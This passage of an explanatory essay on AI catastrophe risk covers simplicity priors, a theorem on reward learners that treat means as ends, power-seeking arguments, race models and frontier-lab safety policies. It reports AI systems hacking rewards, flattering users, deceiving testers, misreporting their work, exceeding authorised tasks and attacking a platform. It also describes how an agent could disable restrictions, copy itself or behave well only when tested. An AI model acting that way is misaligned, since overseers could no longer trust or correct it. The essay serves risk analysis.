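In the four-setting railway junction, the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on the weights. Suppose values come in steps of 0.1 and the test allows one disagreement. Then 41 functions pass: the human value function, and ten alternatives at each of the four settings. Only one of them, which raises the value of the collision to 1, is fully catastrophic. If training were equally likely to produce any of the 41, the probability of catastrophe would be 2.4 per cent. If training nearly always produced the human function, the probability would be close to zero. If training tended to overrate collisions, the probability could be close to one.

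### Simplicity priors

No real training method picks evenly. Cross and colleagues suggest a simplicity prior, which is a distribution that favours functions with short descriptions. To define one, take a universal Turing machine, meaning a machine that can run any program, and feed it random bits. The weight of a value function g is the probability that the machine outputs g:

weight of g = sum of 2^(−length of program), over all programs that output g.

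A ten-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the weight, and a twenty-bit program adds about 1/1,000,000. Up to a constant factor, the weight equals 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of g, the length of the shortest program for g.

There is some evidence that learned functions lean this way. Cross and colleagues cite *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), which fed inputs to three systems and recorded how often each output appeared. The systems were a map from short RNA sequences to their folded shapes, a simple machine that transforms 30-bit strings, and a perceptron (a very basic neural network) with seven inputs. Complex outputs were rare in all three. Complexity sets only an upper limit on an output's probability, so simple outputs can be rare too. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*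 (2022) cautions that predictions based on such complexity estimates vary considerably in accuracy and are sometimes quite poor, though it considers them better than no prediction.

Later work is closer to modern machine learning. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers set a neural network's parameters at random and recorded which true-or-false function it computed. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of estimated complexity, and the way they drew the parameters made little difference. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the standard practice of keeping a network's weights small is already a very strong prior for simplicity.

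### Why the prior gives no number

The trouble is that a description is short only relative to a machine. Winter Cross explains this in a follow-up post, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*. The argument works for any universal machine and any catastrophic proxy, c. With ten bits as an example, it goes like this:

1. Build a new machine that first reads ten bits.
2. If all ten are 0, the new machine runs the old one on the bits that follow. It is therefore still universal, since it can run every program the old one could, at a cost of ten more bits.
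3. If any of the ten is 1, the new machine outputs c.

Of the 1,024 possible openings, 1,023 produce c, so the probability of catastrophe on the new machine is at least 99.9 per cent, even if it was one in a million on the old one. Replacing c with a harmless proxy brings the probability below 0.1 per cent. A longer opening can bring the probability as close to one or zero as we like.

A machine built around one value function is contrived, and Marklund and colleagues would probably call it pathological, the word they use for the language in which an ideal city has the shortest description. But excluding contrived machines doesn't settle the matter, because ordinary machines also differ in how many bits they need to encode an exception to a rule. The following example, which is not in the paper or the post, shows why this difference matters.

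Suppose a junction has 20 switches, and a setting is worth 0.9 times the share of switches set to straight, except that setting all 20 to straight causes a collision and is worth 0. An agent that learns the rule without the exception disagrees with people about only one setting in 1,048,576. But it values the collision setting most, so it is fully catastrophic. Its value function is also simpler than the human one. If stating the exception takes ten bits, a simplicity prior makes the catastrophic function roughly 1,000 times as likely.

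If the human rule instead has no exception, so that having all 20 switches on really is best, a catastrophic agent must add an exception, such as "but the worst setting is worth 1". If that takes ten bits, the same prior makes this agent roughly 1,000 times less likely than one with human values. A preference for simplicity therefore helps when human values are simpler than the flawed ones, and does harm when human values contain exceptions that a simpler rule would miss.

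Cross and colleagues expect natural proxies to be well aligned. The rule without its exception is a counterexample, since nobody would call it unnatural, but it is a special case. Leaving out an exception is catastrophic only if the exception concerns the outcome that the rule ranks highest. If it concerned a middling outcome instead, the simple rule would still rank the right outcome highest. It is hard to guess how often an omitted exception concerns the top outcome, but the highest-ranked outcomes are often unusual ones, where people have had the least opportunity to notice that a rule fails.

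One reader of the follow-up post doubts that a simplicity prior is suitable. Training uses enormous amounts of data, so a learned value function may be about as complex as the data. If so, it would be unsafe to assume that training produces a simple one.

*Solomonoff induction* raises a deeper objection, which is that every method of prediction favours functions that are short in *some* system of description. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't distinguish neural networks from other methods. The paper casts doubt on whether treating a network's prior as a stand-in for a single universal prior is useful or even meaningful. Simplicity has to be judged relative to the particular network. In an earlier post, *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Winter Cross suggests choosing a universal machine that favours the same functions as a real learning algorithm. If a network can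 easily compute sine curves, for instance, they should have short descriptions on that machine.

Researchers could also do without the machine and count how many trained networks are catastrophic. A computer can evaluate a trained network at all 1,048,576 settings of a 20-switch junction and find the one it rates highest. If that setting were harmless for each of 300 separately trained networks, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such networks are catastrophic. This would give a real probability, but only for that junction, kind of network and training method.

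### A learning method that confuses means with ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, proves that in one simple world, a common method of learning from human choices leads to the worst possible result. This happens because people choose things partly for what they lead to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy, but an assistant that sees only the choice may conclude that she enjoys them.

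The world has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε at each step. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and from there the agent can stay or move to the terminal goal, which has a reward of M. From the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 out of every 17 steps in the common state and one step at each goal. Its average reward is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.1 per step, which is the best possible. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets the worst possible average, −1 per step.

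The learning method fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of short clips. It assumes that people judge each clip only by the rewards in it. In the model, they also consider the long-run value of the clip's final state, meaning how good the future looks from there. If two clips start in the same state and end one step later in different states, the choice between them depends only on the difference in long-run value between the end states. The method treats this difference as a difference in reward. By Theorem 2, with unlimited data of this kind and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals long-run value plus a constant.

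If we set the learned reward of the common state to 0, the learned reward is about 16.8 for the instrumental goal and about 18.9 for the terminal goal. The table compares the agent's options.

| What the agent does | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps moving through all three states | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | 16.8 | −1 |

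The agent stays at the instrumental goal for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²) (Theorem 3). For an ε of 1/15, that is any M above about 1.08. The terminal goal is worth reaching only if M is above 1, so at this ε the theorem covers almost every case in which the agent should pursue it.

A much smaller confusion is enough. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted average of true reward and long-run value. With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, the agent gets stuck once the weight on long-run value exceeds about 13 per cent. With M at 1,000 and ε at 1/1,000, the threshold is only 0.2 per cent. Theorem 1 shows that, however small the weight, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the worst outcome.

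If we treat the three courses of action in the table as world states, this agent is fully catastrophic by the criterion for finite worlds, because the one option it ranks highest is the worst for people. Unlike the spike, this error comes from an ordinary learning method and an understandable mistake. More data of the same kind would not correct it, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

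Theorem 3 does not give a general probability, because it covers only one small, special world, where the most rewarding state is hard to revisit and a state that is valuable only as a step towards it is easy to stay in. The paper leaves a theorem for more complex worlds to future work, and describes its definition of confusing means with ends as probably too restrictive for real settings. The theorem also does not include an alignment test. Anyone who checked the option this agent values most would notice that its true average is −1.

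The paper gives a more practical example, an imagined AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned from therapists' choices might reward the first short success and keep producing such successes without curing anyone. The provider would notice and correct this, but might then face the same problem with another intermediate goal.

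### Would most goals lead to catastrophe?

Some researchers argue that catastrophe is likely whatever the details of training, because nearly every goal that isn't quite human leads to it. Yudkowsky's claim that values are fragile is one such argument, and the AI researcher Alexander Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is another. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) summarises the conjecture as saying that the optimal policies for unaligned goals tend to cause catastrophe because they seek power. More resources help an agent pursue almost any goal, and it can't pursue any goal once people have shut it down. An agent could therefore take what people need without valuing harm or even being indifferent to it.

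Turner and colleagues proved a related theorem in 2021 by counting reward functions. In a simplified version, an agent can choose between being shut down and 99 other final outcomes. If any list of 100 different rewards is assigned to the 100 outcomes in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only 1 per cent of the arrangements, so "most" reward functions favour avoiding it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help agents achieve many goals, it doesn't follow that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is what pessimists need to show. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law.

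He has two objections to the counting. First, suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, most reward functions now favour entering it. Either developers can make agents safe by offering them such a network, or we can learn little about what agents will do by counting states. Second, an agent's actual values may not be drawn at random from all possible arrangements. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not at serious risk of having these numbers reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of bad arrangements, but does not make the person more likely to have one of them.

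These objections are strong, and the simplicity prior has a similar difficulty. Counting reward functions means choosing how to weight them, as does choosing a universal machine for the simplicity prior, and training need not match either weighting. But Thorstad's objections count against a method of showing that catastrophe is likely, and don't show that it is unlikely.

He is optimistic because he thinks modern systems learn from a vast range of human writing and understand morality well. He agrees that simple agents have picked up the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such errors become rarer and smaller as training becomes broader. He also told GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would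 infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

One conversation shows that the model can recognise an obvious atrocity, but the agents in the theorems could do the same, since they agree with people about almost every state. Thorstad is right that a slight error, such as valuing green tea a little too much, need not lead to disaster. How small the error must be to avoid disaster depends on how strongly the agent optimises and on which things it values compete with each other, and neither can be inferred from the size of the error alone.

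*but exactly how complex and fragile*, a forum post, makes a similar case for learned values. In the usual examples of fragility, the values are missing something basic, like consciousness, much as a description of a face might leave out the nostrils. Machine learning doesn't usually make that kind of mistake. The version of a face it learns is imperfect but mostly very facelike, and the post suggests that learned values would also be much closer to ours than anything a person could write down.

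The analogy works best for an agent that imitates. A system that draws typical faces only needs to be right about typical faces, whereas a maximiser would look for the image it rates as most facelike, and a small error anywhere could determine which image that is. The post therefore gives a better reason to expect good behaviour from quantilizers, or from agents of limited power, than from the unlimited optimisers in the theorems. According to the post, imperfect alignment would still be a big problem if an AI system suddenly took over the world, though some value would probably survive.

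### Reward hacking in trained systems

Trained systems often exploit errors in their rewards. Thorstad mentions a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on end instead. Cross and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reward hacking occurs even when an aligned model supervises the system. The decline in accuracy that Huang and colleagues (2025) reported is another case.

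Such cases show that imperfect proxies are common, and that an agent values some particular hack more than the behaviour its designers intended. But whether the agent is catastrophic depends on the state it values most, which it may never have come close to reaching and which could be better or worse for people than the hack. Each experiment also uses one optimiser, one starting point and finite power, whereas the definition of a catastrophic value function covers every optimiser and every starting point in the limit. For the same reasons, good behaviour in an experiment doesn't show that the agent would be safe in the limit.

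An agent can come close to its limit in a small enough world. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes 2018 experiments in which agents played Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. Within the game, the first agent resembles the one that never leaves its instrumental goal. But the worst outcome in a game is a low score, so these experiments don't show how much damage the same error would do elsewhere.

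### What an informative model would have to contain

If experiments in safe settings can't show what happens in the limit, we have to rely more on theory. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a theoretical model must include to be informative about extinction. They consider the claim that nearly every goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough, which they call the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It is weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, as does the definition of a catastrophic value function. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

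They illustrate their method with the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A rough model that includes the Moon's motion might test this claim, but a model with a stationary Moon can't, however precise it is in other ways. In the same way, each step of an argument gives a condition that an informative model has to meet.

The argument for extinction has four steps:

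1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An agent with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, since it can use almost anything there as a resource.
3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions on a powerful enough agent fail, because it can work through other people, copy itself, disable the restriction or do something that nobody foresaw.

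The table applies the resulting conditions, and two general ones, to the models of catastrophic agents.

| What the model needs | Do the models of catastrophic agents have it? |
|---|---|
| The things people care about are not built-in labels | The world of atoms in a box does; the railway and the attribute models do not |
| The agent can take apart almost anything for its own use | Only in part: some models limit resources, but none represents people as something the agent could use |
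| Some outcomes represent extinction | Not explicitly, although every finite model has a worst state |
| The agent can get round restrictions from within the world | No |
| The designers tried to reflect reality | To a limited degree |
| Experts can find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are | Yes |

The largest gap is in the fourth row. In the theory of catastrophic agents, the optimiser acts on the world from outside, and a powerful enough agent ends up near its favourite state (property 3). The models therefore assume what the second and fourth steps of the argument are meant to establish, so they can't be evidence for either.

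This gap also affects the limits on power. A quantilizer's fraction q is fixed in the mathematics, but a real limit would be software in the same world as the agent. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could erase the chalk, damage its cameras so that it can't see the circle, or build a second robot that hasn't been given the order. A model that leaves out such possibilities can show what a limit would achieve if it held, but it can't show whether the agent would get around it.

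The last row explains why theorists accept these gaps. Kovarik and colleagues observe that every condition they add makes a model harder to analyse, and that rigorous proofs aren't possible in any of the worlds they describe that meet the other conditions. Experiments might not help either, because they could require building the dangerous systems themselves. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to detect a risk of extinction even if it is real.

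The question can still be divided into parts that simpler models can handle. One part is whether a given alignment test excludes every catastrophic agent, which the theorems settle without any of the missing features. Another is the probability that training produces such an agent, but estimating it requires a model of training, which the theorems don't include.

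## Why would developers deploy a catastrophic agent?

A catastrophic agent that stays in the laboratory does little harm. Developers might deploy one because they have no reason to suspect it is catastrophic, or because they know there is a risk and accept it.

### Deploying an agent that passed its test

In the scenario of Cross and colleagues, researchers deploy any agent that passes the alignment test. Whether they could deploy a catastrophic agent therefore depends only on the test and the world. In the table, |X| is the number of world states and m is the number that people consider perfect.

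| Alignment test | World | When a catastrophic agent can pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agent disagrees with people about at most a share β of states | Finite, with no perfect state | Fully catastrophic: if β ≥ 1/\|X\| |
| The same | Finite, with m perfect states and at least three levels of human value | Fully catastrophic: if β ≥ (m + 1)/\|X\| |
| The agent disagrees by more than α with a probability below β | Continuous | Fully catastrophic: always |
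| The agent wants more of every attribute that people want more of | Bounded set of feasible attributes | η-catastrophic: if some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to people |
| The same | The same | Fully catastrophic, for some human values: if some point can't be compared with any other |

The researchers in this scenario apply their idealised tests correctly, but if training produces a catastrophic agent, it gets the same test result as a safe one.

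Early experience after deployment may not reveal the problem either, because a catastrophic agent can raise human value while its power is low. Suppose the developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their agent is catastrophic. An aligned agent would always produce good early results, and a catastrophic one would produce them 90 per cent of the time. Good results would then lower the probability that the agent is catastrophic only to 9.1 per cent, although they may look like confirmation that the test worked. Testing also provides weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests, because it may behave well only during them.

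Nobody has shown that any commercial AI model is catastrophic in the formal sense, but companies have released models with flaws that their tests missed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was one of the models behind the ChatGPT assistant, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

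OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic model update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model for responses that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began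 to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

Users' approval was a proxy for what was good for them, and the evaluations did not cover the behaviour where the two differed. The harm was limited because people noticed it quickly and could reverse it. OpenAI also had a warning, but it was only a vague impression, weighed against favourable numbers. The company has since committed to blocking launches because of such impressions, even when the numbers look good. This should catch flaws that experienced testers can sense, but an agent that differs from people over only a tiny share of states might not seem wrong to them at all.

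### Deploying an agent despite a known risk

The following decision rule is a simple illustration and does not come from the literature. Suppose that a developer expects a benefit B if an agent turns out well and a loss L if it is catastrophic, and puts the probability of catastrophe at q. On average, deploying the agent is worth (1 − q) · B − q · L, and holding it back is worth 0. The developer therefore deploys if

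q < B / (B + L).

If the loss is 100 times the benefit, the limit is about 1 per cent.

A rival can raise this limit. Suppose that if the developer holds back, the rival will deploy an equally risky agent with probability r, and a catastrophe would cost the developer just as much whoever caused it. Holding back is now worth −r · q · L, and the developer deploys if

q < B / (B + (1 − r) · L).

With r at 0.9, the limit rises to about 9 per cent. The table shows other cases, all with a loss 100 times the benefit.

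| Situation | Limit on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No rival | 1% |
| A rival would deploy with a probability of 0.9 | 9% |
| A rival would deploy with a probability of 0.99 | 50% |
| No rival, but others bear nine tenths of the loss | 9% |
| A rival at 0.9, and others bear nine tenths of the loss | 50% |

Expectations about rivals can be self-fulfilling, so two developers can both deploy a dangerous agent without either being reckless. Suppose each has an agent with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and is 90 per cent sure that the other would deploy. Deploying has an expected value of −4.05B and holding back −4.5B, so each prefers to deploy. If each were sure that the other would hold back, both would hold back, and the expected value would be 0.

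The higher limit also assumes that the developer's agent would replace the rival's. If the rival is just as likely to deploy either way, and the two agents fail independently, the limit goes back to 1 per cent, because deploying adds a second danger without reducing the danger from the rival's agent. A developer who argues that "someone else would do it anyway" therefore has to show that its own agent would prevent the other deployment, or that both agents would have the same flaw.

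The rule counts only what the developer stands to gain or lose. If a catastrophe would harm everyone, most of the loss would fall on people who had no part in the decision. A company can't pay more in compensation than it owns, so legal liability alone doesn't make it bear the full loss from a very large disaster. But others share the benefits too, for example if an agent finds a cure for a disease. A developer who captured a tenth of the benefit and bore a tenth of the loss would have the same limit as one who counted everyone's gains and losses.

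A catastrophic agent may also be useful for years before human value collapses, so the developer might get the benefit even if the collapse comes. If the loss would come ten years later and the developer discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 2.6 per cent.

The rule also omits the option to wait. It recommends deployment when q is 0.5 per cent, but a further round of tests that caught half of all catastrophic agents and rejected no safe ones would reduce the expected loss by a quarter of B. The tests would be worthwhile unless the delay caused a larger loss.

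Finally, the rule requires developers to know q, but they can only guess it. When many developers guess independently, the most optimistic one is the most likely to deploy. If each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. Even if each deployment satisfies the limit, small risks also accumulate over many deployments, as they do over a quantilizer's repeated choices.

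### A race in which safety costs time

The decision rule treats the probability of catastrophe as fixed. Competition could also raise that probability, if developers have to take less care to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

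A team's utility is 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's system succeeds, where e measures enmity between the teams. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more to the outcome of the race than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

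If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same level of safety. They find it by considering a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s · (1 − e), so the extra chance of winning is worth s · e · ε/µ.
3. The team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now has an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs ε/n.
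4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives s = µ/(e · n), or complete safety if this number is above 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. It gains from this only if s − Δ is greater than s · (1 − e), its payoff if it lets the leader win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it is therefore Δ/e.

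The following probabilities of disaster come from their formulas.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | No information | Each team knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

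The risk always falls when enmity is lower or capability matters more. Having more teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weaker.

Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that teams take the most care when they know nothing about capabilities. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies that publish their models' test scores are closer to the case where capabilities are public, in which a narrow lead means little safety. They recommend building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They also note that keeping capabilities secret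 can make trust harder to build, so reducing enmity may conflict with limiting information.

The model makes the strong assumptions that every unit of safety reduces progress by the same amount and that enmity is the same between all teams. The paper mentions several possible refinements, such as uncertain information about capabilities and safety. The model also has no regulators, customers or courts, and the race ends with the first system, so nobody can correct a mistake.

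One of the model's results looks artificial. When two teams know only their own capabilities and µ is 1, disaster still occurs in about one race in three as enmity approaches zero, even though teams that barely care who wins would seem to have little reason to race. They race in the model because a team that takes more care may lose to a weaker one that takes less.

The race model assumes that a team can always choose complete safety if it accepts a lower chance of winning. The theorems about alignment tests suggest that this choice may not exist, since in a continuous world no test of agreement excludes every catastrophic agent. A race could make developers test less, but ending it wouldn't make their tests sufficient. The model can also exaggerate the danger, because alignment work may make a system more useful as well as safer, and so slow a team down less than the model assumes.

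### Why a misaligned system can be attractive

The usefulness of alignment is central to the account in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith considers systems that would seek power in unintended ways in some situations they meet after deployment. This danger differs from a catastrophic value function, and he tries to avoid models of utility maximisation. But the question of why developers would deploy such a system is the same, because both kinds of system can behave well in every test.

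Carlsmith begins with a reason for optimism. Systems that misunderstand instructions or obviously do the wrong thing aren't worth deploying, even for a selfish developer. If developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right goals, we should expect companies to have trouble selling the robots, rather than expect robots to kill many people's cats. He therefore worries about systems that are useful and appear well behaved, which he fears are much easier to build than systems that are safe in every situation they will meet.

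He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. In the laboratory, the chimpanzees design vaccines and clean energy technology in return for food and entertainment. They have no wish to help people, and would seize power if that got them more food or entertainment. A pandemic would create great pressure to use their vaccine designs. Some people would want the chimpanzees' help to win elections or wars, and those who refused it would fall behind. As the chimpanzees gained influence, they would be in more situations where seizing power would get them more of what they wanted.

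Developers who suspect that an AI system is unsafe could face the same temptation. Carlsmith lists several reasons to deploy: profit, power, prestige, the excitement of discovery, the wish to solve social problems, and the fear that someone else will deploy first. Developers may also expect to profit before anything goes wrong, or to contain the damage when it does. A capable system with long-term goals could add to the pressure by working to get itself deployed, since deployment would give it more influence.

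Disasters are expensive for those who cause them, which should discourage developers from deploying a catastrophic agent. Carlsmith mentions the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies, like AI developers, compete to be first, but regulation, legal liability and market forces have prevented a race to the bottom on safety. Developers also have a personal reason for caution, since a large enough disaster would harm them and their families.

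These comparisons support caution about familiar dangers more than about catastrophic agents. Boeing paid after its aircraft crashed, but the prospect of paying did not prevent the crashes. Regulators can assess a drug's effects at the doses patients will take, whereas an agent whose power grows after deployment is more like a drug whose dose keeps rising beyond anything in the trial. How reassuring the drug comparison is therefore depends partly on how far developers can limit that growth.

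A better reason for hope is that weaker systems may fail first, giving people a warning while the damage is small. Carlsmith expects such warnings and thinks they would help, but doubts that they would be enough, because recognising a problem doesn't solve it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems would also make fewer visible mistakes, so the problem might seem to have gone away. He points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, but countries still haven't solved the problem. He admits that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace, which would make it easier to act on.

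### How companies have responded to known risks

Several leading developers have promised to halt development and deployment under set conditions if their safeguards are insufficient, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The report is a review of early safety policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, weakened its commitment to pause development. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race with public information, where the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. It also resembles the decision rule with a rival, where holding back achieves less if someone else is likely to go ahead. The change doesn't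 show that Anthropic deployed anything dangerous. But if several companies adopted the same condition, none of them might be obliged to pause in a close race.

OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 despite strong competition. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involved a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

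Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the announcement came on the day Anthropic launched a new model. This counts against the simplest prediction of the race model, that a team facing a close rival will lower its standards. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Earlier in the summer, hundreds of its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security exercise. By the time of the announcement, the company also faced a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general and a possible Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Carlsmith expects consequences like these to favour caution, and we can't separate their influence from that of the test results using the reports.

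The decision also concerned a model with visible faults, and Carlsmith already predicts that developers will hold back some such models. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that passed its tests. Asianet Newsable adds that the company intended to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. If that training removes the deception that testers observed, OpenAI will still have to find out whether the model has become honest or just better at hiding its deception.

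OpenAI proposed a more demanding standard of evidence in the same week. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context, and safety-critical industries have long used them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the new abilities that emerge as models improve make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

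The guidelines cover training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, track whether models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work must stop. They should also keep records that nobody can alter, and use monitoring that automatically pauses a run before it causes harm.

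By November, OpenAI had extended some of these ideas to deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Because the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment during research, it trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

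Safety cases could reduce the risk that developers unknowingly deploy a catastrophic agent. In Cross and colleagues' scenario, developers deploy an agent once it passes a test. With a safety case, they would also have to explain why the test is good evidence. Agreement on sampled states couldn't support this explanation alone, so developers would need further support, such as a reason to believe that the agent's values can't change abruptly between similar states, or a reliable limit on its power.

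When developers already know about a risk, whether they deploy depends a lot on who decides if the safety case is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. But a company that judges its own safety case is still weighing other people's losses against its own benefits. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models unless someone outside the company has verified their safety.
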